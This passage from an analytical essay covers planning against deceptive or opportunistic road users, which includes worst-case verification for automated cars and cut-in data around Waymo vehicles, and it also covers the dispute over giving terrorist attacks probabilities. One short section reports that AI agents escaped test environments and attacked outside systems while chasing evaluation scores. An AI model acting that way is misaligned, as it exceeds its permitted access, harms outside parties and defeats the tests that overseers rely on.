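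*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated car that meets someone crossing the road, who could be a pedestrian moving at up to 2 metres a second or a Segway rider who can reach 8. The car updates its belief about which he is as he moves. The paper treats the encounter as a game over both the positions and this belief, whereas earlier methods calculated a safe plan as if the belief would never change. In this game, the person may act ambiguously to exploit the ambiguity later, and the car can act to make him reveal which type he is.

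Their guarantee rests on one assumption about the deceiver. He may take an action only if the car already gives at least 20 per cent probability to some type that could take it. They tested the policy in 1,000 randomised simulations of a simplified crossing, and then again with a person who broke the rule by taking actions from types that the car considered as little as 5 per cent likely:

| The car's policy | Failures, rule kept | Failures, rule broken | Average time to finish, rule kept |
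|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most probable type | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |
| Ignores types below 20%, guards against the rest | 3.1% | 3.7% | 5.2 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 3.3% | 4.7 s |
| Guards against every type, learns nothing | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |

When the rule holds, the policy is as safe as guarding against every type and takes about a quarter less time. When the rule fails, it is hardly better than the policy that ignores unlikely types. The threshold is a judgement about how reliably the car identifies people's types, and Hu and colleagues suggest choosing it by testing the car's inferences on a large dataset. That is sensible for telling pedestrians from Segway riders. But if "hostile driver" were one of the types, with a starting probability of one in a million, his special actions would be below any practical threshold until he took one. If the designers lowered the threshold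 to include him, the car would guard against him all the time and the policy would lose its speed advantage.

### Time to recognise against time to brake

Using their framework, Bansal and colleagues calculated that a robot needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to recognise that a walker is going straight. The longest time is finite because the calculation restricts the walker to actions that are likely for someone going straight, and even the least informative of these gives the robot some evidence. A hostile driver who can imitate ordinary drivers can avoid giving such evidence by driving normally, and so can delay recognition for as long as he likes.

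The car has much less time than that to respond. If a car follows another at the same speed and both can brake equally hard, the car behind avoids a collision only if its delay before braking is shorter than the time it takes to cover the gap. The competent driver in UN Regulation No. 157 starts braking after 1.15 seconds, and building up gradually to full braking has the same effect as about 0.3 seconds of further delay. That driver therefore needs a gap of about 1.45 seconds, or 44 metres at 30 metres a second. An automated car should react faster, but one that needed 3.2 seconds of observation would be far too slow.

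Some attacks give more warning because they physically take longer. In the U-turn, a car that pulls out from rest at 3 metres per second squared needs about a second and a half to move sideways by the width of a lane. The approaching car covers 32 metres in that time but can stop in 22 metres if it brakes as hard as possible, so it may be able to stop in time if it reacts to the first movement. A hostile driver who has already merged doesn't have to cross a lane, and full braking takes effect almost at once.

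When the car ahead brakes, the car behind has to detect the braking, which its sensors can measure directly, but it doesn't have to recognise hostility. It has to take any precaution it needs against unforeseeable braking beforehand, by keeping a longer gap or driving more slowly.

### Where intent matters

Intent usually makes no difference to the immediate manoeuvre. The car should brake whether the driver ahead is drunk or wants the insurance money. *PaniCar* (2025) describes a weakness in driver-assistance systems that can cause harm by accident or through a deliberate attack. The flashing lights of emergency vehicles disturb the software that detects objects, and the paper links this to 16 documented collisions between Teslas and emergency vehicles, none of them intended. An attacker could use the same kind of lights on purpose, either at random places and times or when a particular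 car comes near. Either way, the car needs a detector that the lights don't disturb, and until it has one it should slow down when it encounters them.

Intent matters more when the best manoeuvre depends on what the other driver will do next. After a near miss, a careless driver will probably try to help by steering away or slowing down, but a hostile driver may steer towards the escape route. Swerving onto the hard shoulder may therefore be the better choice if the other driver is careless and the worse one if they are hostile.

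Telling the two apart also matters after a first collision. An automated car that has been hit will normally stop and wait, and in the Waymo case the SUV reversed into the car a second time. Suppose a careless driver who has just reversed into someone does it again one time in 200, and a hostile driver one time in two. The second impact then multiplies the odds that the driver is hostile by 100, on top of whatever the first one showed. The car could reasonably act on such evidence well before it was certain, by driving a short distance away, keeping the doors locked and calling for help, because little would be lost if the driver was only confused.

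People tend to blame the car behind for a rear-end collision, which makes staged crashes profitable, so the other driver's intent can decide who pays. Investigators have more time than the car to judge that intent, and better evidence. The car's recordings show how the other driver behaved before and after the collision, and a company with a large fleet can check whether the same vehicle appears in several incidents. If an ordinary driver brakes to a standstill after one merge in a million, he will almost never do it twice in front of the same fleet. A repeat is therefore strong evidence that the driver is not ordinary, though he might be habitually drunk rather than malicious. Someone who attacks only once, or changes cars, leaves no such pattern.

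The makers also need to judge intent if they want to estimate the share of drivers who are hostile, and automatic flags are nearly useless for that. The detector described earlier would flag 1 per cent of drivers if none were hostile, and 1.00009 per cent if one in a million were. To tell these rates apart, the makers would have to know the false alarm rate to about one part in 11,000. They would do better to investigate crashes one by one, as the reviewers of Waymo's reports did, although this gives only a few cases and uncertain judgements.

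### Agents that are neither careless nor hostile

AI agents, which are programs that choose their own steps towards a goal, don't fit the description of a deliberate attacker or a careless person. Reports published in 2026 describe agents that broke out of their test environments and attacked outside systems while trying to do well in an evaluation. These actions were improbable to anyone who expected the agents to stay within the task. They were not slips, but nothing suggests that the agents aimed to do harm. An agent that searches for a high score will take a harmful action when it raises the score, and may repeat it at every similar opportunity. Many copies of one agent may do so at once, so their errors don't average out as those of many careless drivers do. Developers can run the same agent thousands of times and count how often it takes such actions, which they can't do with a human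 attacker, but the count is reliable only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use.

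## Worst-case models of others, their limits, and how their caution is exploited

Carmakers can prepare for hostile drivers that a car can't recognise in time by requiring every manoeuvre to be safe whatever the people nearby do. They then don't need to estimate what share of drivers is hostile, but they have to decide whether to plan for everything that is physically possible, everything the law allows, or everything it seems reasonable to expect. If they plan for fewer actions, the car has more room to drive, but an adversary has more ways to catch it unprepared. If they plan for more, the car becomes hesitant, and people who notice can exploit that.

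### Everything physically reachable

Tyre grip limits how quickly a car can change its velocity. If the limit is *a*, then after *t* seconds the car must be within ½*at*² of where it would have been at constant speed and direction. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) uses a limit of 8 metres per second squared for vehicles. The circle around a car's expected position then has a radius of 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three. An automated car's plan is safe if it keeps the car outside every other vehicle's circle at each moment. This holds even if another driver is trying to cause a crash, because his tyres have the same limit.

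The car must look ahead for as long as it needs to reach a safe state, which usually means stopping. A car travelling at 20 metres a second stops in 2.5 seconds if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and in that time the other car's circle grows to a radius of 25 metres. If it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it takes five seconds to stop and the radius reaches 100 metres. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) used 4 metres per second squared as a compromise, and warned that emergency manoeuvres designed for comfort make the car more likely to drive too cautiously.

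Even this set contains only the road users the car has detected, so it can miss a cyclist hidden behind a van. According to *Don't double it* (2026), early planners therefore assumed that an infinitely long vehicle might come out of any hidden area at maximum speed. Koschi and Althoff place imaginary "phantom" road users at the edges of what the car can see.

Some limits that look physical are choices. By default, Koschi and Althoff assume that a pedestrian accelerates at no more than 1 metre per second squared and never exceeds 2 metres a second, a brisk walk. Under these limits, a person standing on the kerb could be at most 2 metres into the road after two seconds. Someone who broke into a run, accelerating at 3 metres per second squared, would be 6 metres into it in the same time.

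No set can rule out all collisions. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway. It cannot stop one of them from driving into it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. Engineers therefore often settle for a weaker guarantee called passive safety, which requires the car to be stationary when a collision happens. The Waymo that stopped and was then hit twice by a reversing SUV met that requirement.

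### Everything lawful

An automated car that plans for every manoeuvre other vehicles' tyres allow will often find no safe path. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich therefore consider only the manoeuvres that traffic rules permit. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), they call their aim legal safety, which means that the automated car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the rules.

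Koschi and Althoff take most of their rules from the international convention on road traffic. They assume that vehicles do not reverse, leave the road, enter a lane meant for oncoming traffic or take someone else's right of way. They allow for drivers exceeding the speed limit by up to 20 per cent, but assume that a vehicle merging in front of the automated car leaves a safe distance. The software calculates where each road user could physically be and removes the places that a rule forbids.

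The car then checks its plans while it drives, a method known as online verification. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe the cycle:

1. The ordinary planning software proposes a path, typically by assuming that other vehicles will carry on as they are.
2. The safety software calculates every place that other road users could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
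3. It looks for an emergency manoeuvre that branches off the proposed path, such as stopping or swerving onto the hard shoulder, and stays clear of all those places.
4. If it finds one, the car follows the first part of the proposed path and keeps the manoeuvre in memory.
5. If the next cycle yields no new emergency manoeuvre, the car carries out the one in memory.

The car therefore always checks an emergency manoeuvre before it needs one. Because the check covers only this manoeuvre and the beginning of the path, it looks just a few seconds ahead, which keeps the predicted sets from filling the road. The planning software can be unreliable without making the car unsafe. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested a planner that did not account for other road users, and report that the car still carried out only safe paths. *SanDRA* (2025) uses such predictions to constrain a language model that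 makes driving decisions.

When a driver breaks the rules, the software adjusts its assumptions for that driver individually. If the driver exceeds the assumed maximum speed, the software raises that driver's maximum to the measured speed plus a margin. If the driver reverses at more than 1 metre a second, the software drops the assumption that the vehicle won't reverse. According to the page for *SPOT*, CommonRoad's tool for making such predictions, dropping an assumption enlarges the area the other vehicle might occupy and so shrinks the area where the automated car can drive.

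Koschi and Althoff ran the predictor in a test vehicle on four drives along a 17-kilometre route to Munich in March 2019. They worked out the car's own paths afterwards because the authorities had not yet approved automated driving. The software had to drop its assumption that a vehicle would not reverse in 2 per cent of cases, raise a pedestrian's maximum speed in 6 per cent, and let cyclists leave the mapped road in 31 per cent. Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these violations to measurement errors and gaps in the map. One vehicle appeared to reverse at about 36 kilometres an hour, which was surely an error. An apparent violation is therefore weak evidence that a driver is dangerous, but it still reduces the space in which the automated car can drive.

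The adjustment comes only after the first violation. The stored emergency manoeuvre was safe against lawful behaviour but may not be safe against what the other driver has just done. In a simulation by Pek and colleagues, the car avoids a pedestrian who walks out on a red light, but its prediction already covered any movement the pedestrian could make with an acceleration of up to 0.6 metres per second squared. If a violation makes a collision inevitable, Koschi and Althoff would have the car switch to reducing the damage.

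The rule about merging matters most for the motorway car. Without it, the automated car would have to assume that every vehicle in the next lane could swerve in at any moment, which would leave it almost no free space. Koschi and Althoff show a scene on a multi-lane road where this rule leaves the car room to drive. If both cars travel at 20 metres a second with equally good brakes, and the automated car reacts within one second, the merging driver must leave a gap of 20 metres. The driver who wants a crash merges with a gap of 8 metres and brakes, breaking the rule that lets the car drive normally.

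Koschi and Althoff reply to such objections that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than no guarantee, and that most probabilistic methods offer none. This is a good argument about who is responsible for a crash, since nobody could reasonably blame the automated car for the hostile merge, but it doesn't protect the passengers from injury.

### Everything reasonable

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed an influential set of assumptions about what other drivers can reasonably be expected to do. They started from the difficulty of proving safety with statistics. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours of driving. To show that automated cars are a thousand times safer, their makers would have to test them for a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and repeat the test after every change to the driving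 software.

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. Human drivers could not drive at all if they had to allow for the extreme worst case, so they make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave. RSS sets such assumptions as numerical limits, and the car must be safe against any behaviour within those limits. It has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others haven't given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

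The rule about not hitting someone from behind leads to a minimum following distance. The formula assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as is reasonable. The car behind, at worst, accelerates until it responds and then brakes gently:

safe gap = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b* − *w*² ÷ 2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes *ρ* seconds to respond, accelerates at no more than *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The car ahead brakes at no more than *B*. The first three terms add up to the distance the car behind needs to stop, and the last is the distance the car ahead covers while stopping. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

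Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second. The car behind responds after one second, accelerates by at most 3 metres per second squared until then, and brakes by at least 4. If the car ahead brakes at no more than 8, the safe gap is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 62.6 metres. Only the last term changes with the assumption about the car ahead:

| Hardest braking assumed for the car ahead | Distance it covers while stopping | Safe gap |
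|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 54.3 m |
| 8 m/s² | 25 m | 62.6 m |
| 10 m/s² | 20 m | 67.6 m |
| No limit | 0 m | 87.6 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which keeps this distance, and brakes whenever the gap becomes too short, never hits the car ahead. They acknowledge that the proof fails if the car ahead brakes harder than *B*, which it may be physically able to do. They want regulators to set *B* and the other parameters, since these define what every driver may assume about others.

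An attacker who read a published *B* of 8 would therefore learn that he could get outside the proof with a car able to brake at 10. If *B* were a physical limit, the proof would still cover him when he braked as hard as his tyres allow. But a driver who steers into a concrete barrier stops almost at once, faster than tyres could stop him. Only the last row of the table covers that case, because it treats every car ahead as standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this does not allow a normal flow of traffic.

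An attacker who brakes harder than the limit may still not cause a crash. At a gap of 62.6 metres, if he brakes at 10 metres per second squared and the automated car does the worst that the formula allows, it hits him at about 23 kilometres an hour. But if it holds its speed for the second before it responds, it stops with 12 metres to spare. The formula's cautious assumptions about the automated car absorb much of the attacker's extra braking. The makers control how that car behaves, so they could remove this slack by assuming that it never accelerates before it responds and always brakes at 8. The safe gap would then shrink to 20 metres, and the same attack would cause a collision at 32 kilometres an hour.

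An easier method for the attacker is to cut in front of the automated car, leaving it less than the safe distance. Under RSS, he is responsible if he cuts in recklessly, and the automated car must brake until the gap is safe again. If he brakes fully before then, the proof does not rule out a crash.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes technical standards, turned the same idea into IEEE 2846 in 2022. The standard lists a minimum set of assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that any safety model must consider. According to the IEEE slides *Overview of P2846* (2022), the working group considered assuming that people could jump sideways into the road at a moment's notice, but chose to assume only what experience makes foreseeable.

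*An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that the standard leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. IEEE (2024) has since issued guidance (IEEE 3321) on choosing values for the assumptions and updating them as a situation develops.

Choosing the bounds for a worst-case model can reintroduce a fitted model. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) uses recorded traffic to derive bounds for the standard's assumptions in four scenarios, based on how often each behaviour occurs. Such a bound works as a likelihood threshold, so an attacker can still exploit it by acting improbably.

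A single reasonable value also can't suit every road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat, dry tarmac, and argues that nobody would want to use a car that kept a following distance safe on both. It proposes dividing driving conditions into small regions and proving safety within each, which requires the car to know which region it is in.

### When caution stops the car

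If every path overlaps somebody's reachable set, a car that may only take paths outside those sets must stand still. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Pek and colleagues acknowledge that the sets can grow until they block the whole drivable area. *Don't double it* adds that excessive caution can cause deadlock in dense traffic and create danger by making the automated car unpredictable to others.

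The rules in the lawful set keep this under control only when the car's software has them. On the Munich drives, the software usually found a safe path, but in a few situations it could not. In one, it lacked the information that an oncoming vehicle had to give way, so its prediction included the possibility that the vehicle would cross the automated car's lane.

People walking through a crowd rarely freeze, because they expect others to make a little room. Researchers have proposed that robots avoid freezing by expecting the same. But this expectation is also a behaviour model, and a person who wants to collide with the robot, or just wants it out of the way, won't make room.

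Freezing sets in quickly as pedestrians become more frequent. Suppose a car waits at a crossing and moves only when no pedestrian will step out for five seconds. If pedestrians arrive at random, one every ten seconds on average, the average wait is about 1.5 seconds. It rises to 17 seconds if one arrives every two seconds, and to more than two minutes if one arrives every second.

### Why it pays to step in front of a car that always yields

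How many people step out depends on what they expect the car to do. Adam Millard-Ball treated the encounter as a game in a 2018 article on pedestrians and automated cars. According to *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026), he found that if a car always yields, everyone nearby does best by taking the available gap, and exploitation should become widespread.

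Suppose a pedestrian thinks being hit is 100,000 times as bad as waiting for a car to pass. Stepping out makes sense if the chance of being hit is below one in 100,000. A human driver may be looking at his phone or refuse to slow down, and if that happens one time in a thousand, the pedestrian should wait. If the car always stops, he should go, and an opportunist like him needs to know nothing else about the car.

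In the example of the crossing, suppose half the pedestrians used to let cars pass and the other half stepped out, one every two seconds. Once those who waited learn that the car always stops, they step out too, the rate doubles, and the car's average wait rises about eightfold. A test fleet that few people recognise would not reveal this.

Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed an experiment in which 50 people drove through a junction in a virtual-reality simulator and met an automated car there. One version of the car always yielded, one never did, and one imitated human drivers. Their counts of who crossed first give these shares:

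| Automated car | Driver went first when the car had right of way | Driver went first when the driver had right of way | Driver went first when right of way was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% | 73% |
| Imitates human drivers | 45% | 69% | 60% |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% | 6% |

When the car always yielded, right of way made little difference to who went first. When right of way was unclear, drivers also accelerated earlier towards this car than towards the others. This fits Millard-Ball's prediction but doesn't prove that drivers were exploiting the car. It waited before crossing, so a driver who went first may only have accepted an offer to go first. Broaddus and colleagues were studying how to model drivers' reactions, not how aggressive drivers were, and they used a simulator, where nobody can be hurt. In the bottom row, drivers almost always gave way to a car that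 never yielded, even when it was their turn.

### How drivers cut in front of Waymo's cars

Road data show a smaller effect. Alhuraish and colleagues used Waymo's public recordings of traffic around its cars. In 25,906 clips of about nine seconds each, from motorways and main roads, their software found 706 cases of a human driver cutting in front of the Waymo and 3,172 cases of a human driver cutting in front of another human driver nearby.

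| | In front of the Waymo | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the merging car | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

Drivers typically left the Waymo two metres less space, and the difference was about as large when the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 kilometres an hour (7.51 metres against 9.25). The two groups overlap a great deal. If we picked one case of each kind at random, the gap in front of the Waymo would be shorter about 57 per cent of the time.

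Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may deliberately take gaps in front of an automated car that they would not take in front of a person, because they know it won't speed up to keep them out. Or they may have noticed, without thinking about it, that the car brakes smoothly and reliably, and correctly judged that a short gap is less dangerous in front of it than in front of a person. The recordings show positions and speeds but not motives, so they can't distinguish these explanations. They also can't rule out that the Waymo's long following gap affects where people merge.

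Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, which we would not expect if many drivers were trying to intimidate it or crash into it. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the Waymo's braking prevents such gaps from lasting. Drivers may also feel no need to force their way in when they expect the car to let them in.

Alhuraish and colleagues' argument that higher speeds point to exploitation is weak. The typical driver who merged in front of the Waymo was going about 7 kilometres an hour faster than it, compared with 4 for those who merged in front of a human driver. They read this as a higher closing speed, but a car that merges ahead at a higher speed pulls away, which makes a short gap safer. The measurements also contain an error. The reported median of the smallest distance during the manoeuvre, 12.1 metres, is larger than the median gap at the moment of merging, which is impossible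 if both measure the same distance.

The result still matters for behaviour models because it shows that the lawful set excludes ordinary impatient merges as well as deliberate attacks. Taking the medians as one typical case, the merging car travels at about 52 kilometres an hour and the Waymo at 45. If both can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the Waymo responds in one second, Koschi and Althoff's merging rule would require a gap of about 9 metres, which is more than the typical driver leaves.

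Alhuraish and colleagues also summarise earlier studies with similar results. In a 2022 field experiment by Soni and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated car and followed it more closely, which the researchers attributed to its defensive driving. Wen and colleagues found in Waymo's recordings that drivers followed automated cars at shorter intervals and less steadily than human-driven ones. In 2019, Rahmati and colleagues had found shorter following distances behind an instrumented automated car.

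All this is impatience or confidence more than aggression, but it can still be dangerous. Closer following would make rear-end collisions more likely. These were already the most common kind in Understanding AI's review of Waymo crashes, though the review does not show that close following caused them.

Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that motion planners add at least two metres to the distance they keep. That would restore the margin if drivers kept merging as before, but the larger gap would probably lead more drivers to cut in, which would use up some of the extra distance. They also ask whether automated cars should vary their behaviour slightly so that drivers can't rely on it. This could work against opportunists, who have to start merging before they know how the car will respond, but not against a hostile driver who is already in front.

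### People who block the car

Blocking a robotaxi takes less skill than cutting in front of one. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, a woman there filmed two men who stood in front of her Waymo and demanded her phone number while the car stayed still. Such cases become known through videos and news reports, so they don't show how often people block robotaxis.

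The men were deliberate adversaries, but the car may have predicted their behaviour accurately. It stopped because they were in its way, as any car should. The mistake lies in the safety specification, because online verification and RSS both treat a stationary car as safe, even when somebody is threatening the passenger. The precautions that make sense after a suspicious collision, such as moving away when there is clear space and calling for help, would work here too, without making the car less careful about hitting people.

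Press reports from late 2025 describe Waymo making its cars more assertive, which seems a sensible response to opportunists. A car that takes its turn at a junction while the other driver still has time to stop no longer rewards everyone who edges forward, and the simulator results suggest that most drivers would give way. But the car will sometimes go ahead when the other driver is distracted rather than bluffing, so its makers have to leave it enough room to brake.

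Assertive driving works only while the other person believes the car might not yield, and no company can credibly commit its cars to driving into someone who refuses to move. A more assertive car may go first at more junctions and lose fewer gaps in traffic, but a person who steps in front of it and stays there can still stop it.

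## Whether a deliberate attacker can be given a probability

A government can't prepare for the worst terrorist attack at every one of the thousands of ports, power lines and public buildings it protects, so it has to decide which to protect first. Around 2010, risk analysts in the United States argued over whether estimated probabilities of attack help with that decision or make it worse.

### How the dispute began

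In 2004 a presidential directive ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the threat of biological attack at regular intervals. DHS chose probabilistic risk analysis, a method that engineers had developed to study accidents in nuclear reactors. Analysts draw an event tree, which begins with a terrorist's choice of weapon and target and branches wherever things could go one way or another. They then multiply the probabilities along each branch. In its simplest form, the calculation for one attack is

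risk = *P*(attack) × *P*(success if attempted) × loss if it succeeds

Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. Engineers can test a fence or a detector to estimate vulnerability, but no test can measure the threat, so intelligence experts usually estimate it by judgement.

In 2006, DHS asked the US National Research Council to review its work. A council committee led by Gregory Parnell recommended in January 2008 that DHS treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who watch American defences and choose whatever best serves their aims. Analysts would model the terrorist's decision and derive the probability of an attack from that model, instead of taking it directly from experts.

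### The case for probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended DHS's method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They treat a probability as a degree of belief. An analyst who gives an attack a 10 per cent chance is reporting what she believes based on the intelligence she has, and would revise the figure if she learned more. They see no fundamental difference between this and a probability for a flood or a pump failure, since every probability depends on what the person assigning it knows.

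One objection to giving an attack a probability is that intelligence is too patchy to support numbers. Supporters reply that governments already act on this intelligence, using words that people read differently. A US estimate of 1951 called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board responsible, put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour, while the State Department had understood them to be much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues on the estimate what they had meant, their answers ran from 80 to 20 in favour to 80 to 20 against. Numbers would have exposed the disagreement at once, which is a good reason to write them down but little reason to trust them.

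The other objection is that terrorists adapt. Ezell and colleagues propose estimating the probabilities from present defences and known intentions, then estimating them again after any new defence. Equipping airliners against shoulder-fired missiles, for instance, should make terrorists less likely to use such missiles. They admit that analysts can hardly know whether terrorists have noticed a defence or changed their plans because of it, and therefore propose showing officials both the original and revised figures.

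Experts also find comparisons easier to make than absolute estimates. An expert who couldn't say how likely a nuclear attack is in the next ten years might still judge a "dirty bomb" made with hospital material more likely than an improvised nuclear device, because a dirty bomb is easier to build. A ranking like this may be all that officials need to set priorities.

Treating probability as belief lets analysts give a figure for something that has never happened, but the figure is a weaker basis for a safety guarantee. Nobody can check a belief about a particular terrorist group the way anyone with enough recordings can check whether one driver in a million brakes fully after a merge.

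### A ranking that the attacker reads

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that a terrorist, unlike a flood, may read a risk assessment and act on it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. He carries out the third, so the attacks that the experts ranked as most likely have no chance of happening.

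Ranking the five attacks differently wouldn't help, since one of them would still be third. Reassessing them wouldn't help either if the attacker reads the new ranking. The experts could avoid the problem by calling all five equally likely, but that would leave officials without priorities.

Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who doesn't know which attacks would work and trusts the defenders' judgement. He attempts whichever attack they think most likely to succeed, so their prediction always comes true. A ranking from a random number generator would be just as accurate. The defenders might give identical estimates in both examples, and whether those estimates turn out right depends entirely on the attacker's rule.

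Few real attackers will follow either rule exactly or have a copy of the ranking. They may still infer part of the ranking from where guards and detectors appear, much as a group can learn about a passenger profile by seeing which members the guards search.

### Why secrecy is not enough

Keeping the assessment secret would mostly solve that problem, but Brown and Cox's main example shows a failure that secrecy would not prevent. An attacker can make only one attack, on port A or port B. Both sides agree that an attack on A has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding and an attack on B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an undefended port kills a million people. The defender can spend her whole budget on one port, which reduces the deaths there to 100,000, or split it, which reduces the deaths at either port to 200,000. The attacker cares only about succeeding, and her defences reduce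 the deaths without changing his chance of success.

A simple analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B, where his chance is better. The defender therefore spends everything on B and expects 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 deaths. If she split the budget, she would expect 120,000.

Now suppose the attacker can find out, before he commits himself, whether an attack on B would work:

1. There is a 60 per cent chance that his research shows B would succeed. He then attacks B and succeeds.
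2. There is a 40 per cent chance that it shows B would fail. He then attacks A, where he has a 30 per cent chance.
3. Defending only B saves 900,000 lives in the first case and none in the second. The expected saving is 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
4. Splitting the budget saves 800,000 lives whichever attack succeeds. The expected saving is 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

This attacker never sees the assessment and would have no use for it. The plan fails because he knows something about B when he chooses that the defender didn't know when she planned. Her experts may be perfectly calibrated, and attacks on B would succeed 60 per cent of the time, as they estimated, but he attempts only the ones that would work.

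His research might tell him less than this, or more. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can learn nothing useful, and one who can research both ports and picks A if both attacks would work. Their assumptions give these expected deaths:

| Where the defender spends the budget | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker learns whether B would work | Attacker learns about both ports |
|---|---|---|---|
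| All on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| All on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know which column applies, several probabilities of attack are consistent with everything she knows. Brown and Cox call such a range an uncertainty set, and recommend the defence whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest, which here is the split budget.

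They also write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both ports, because he then gives up 28 per cent of the time. He does attack least often in that case, but every attack he makes succeeds, so the risk of harm is 72 per cent, compared with 60 per cent when he learns nothing.

The example shows that experts can go wrong by leaving out what an attacker may learn, but it doesn't show that they can't assign probabilities to his choice of target. A defender who knew that he could research B would, using only her own information, give B a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.4, and would split the budget. If she were unsure whether he could do the research, she could assign a probability to that too, and would split the budget if that probability was above 62.5 per cent. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, and say that they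 should. Ezell and colleagues could answer that a probability conditional on present knowledge should already allow for it. In this example the two sides seem closer than their language suggests.

### When the three factors depend on each other

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already criticised the product formula for ignoring correlations between its factors. In the port example, threat and vulnerability are correlated because the attacker attempts B only when the attempt will work. The formula should therefore use a vulnerability of 100 per cent, although a test of the port would give 60 per cent.

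Brown and Cox describe a similar effect when conditions vary from day to day and the attacker waits until his chance of success is high enough. Suppose the chance on any day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 50 per cent succeeds 75 per cent of the time and waits two days on average. One who waits for at least 90 per cent succeeds 95 per cent of the time and waits ten days on average. An engineer who tested the defences on random days would measure an average success rate of 50 per cent and underestimate both attackers' chances.

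Even a complete record of past attacks can mislead. Brown and Cox invented this one, in which the defender sees only the bottom row:

| Successful attacks | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed more often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous only because elite attackers mostly use it, but the defender will strengthen her defences against it because of how it looks. If the new defences push everyone towards type B and the success rates there stay the same, the share of attacks that succeed rises from 29 to 49 per cent. The example doesn't explain why elite attackers chose type A a thousand times when type B worked so much better for them, and they may have had a reason that would keep them from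 switching.

### The exchange of replies

Ezell and Andrew Collins responded with a letter to the journal *Risk Analysis*. Brown and Cox (2011) quoted and answered it in the same issue, in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell and Collins complained that Brown and Cox had repackaged limitations Ezell's team had already identified. They also objected that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the proposed methods would scale up to real terrorism risk analysis.

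Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample disproves a general claim. Both points are sound, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice, or whether their own recommendation would do better across thousands of real targets.

The evidence on expert forecasts is also weaker than Brown and Cox suggest. They cite Philip Tetlock's research on political judgement to claim that experts' probabilities for what other nations and leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. The letter had cited a US military early-warning system for international crises, whose standards were 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that very simple models could nearly meet those standards by predicting that current conditions would continue,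 even though such models miss the start and end of every conflict. This shows that the standards were easy to meet, but it does not show that the system's better models did badly. Brown and Cox cite no test of forecasts of terrorist attacks, which are so rare that such a test would be difficult.

### Letting the attacker choose

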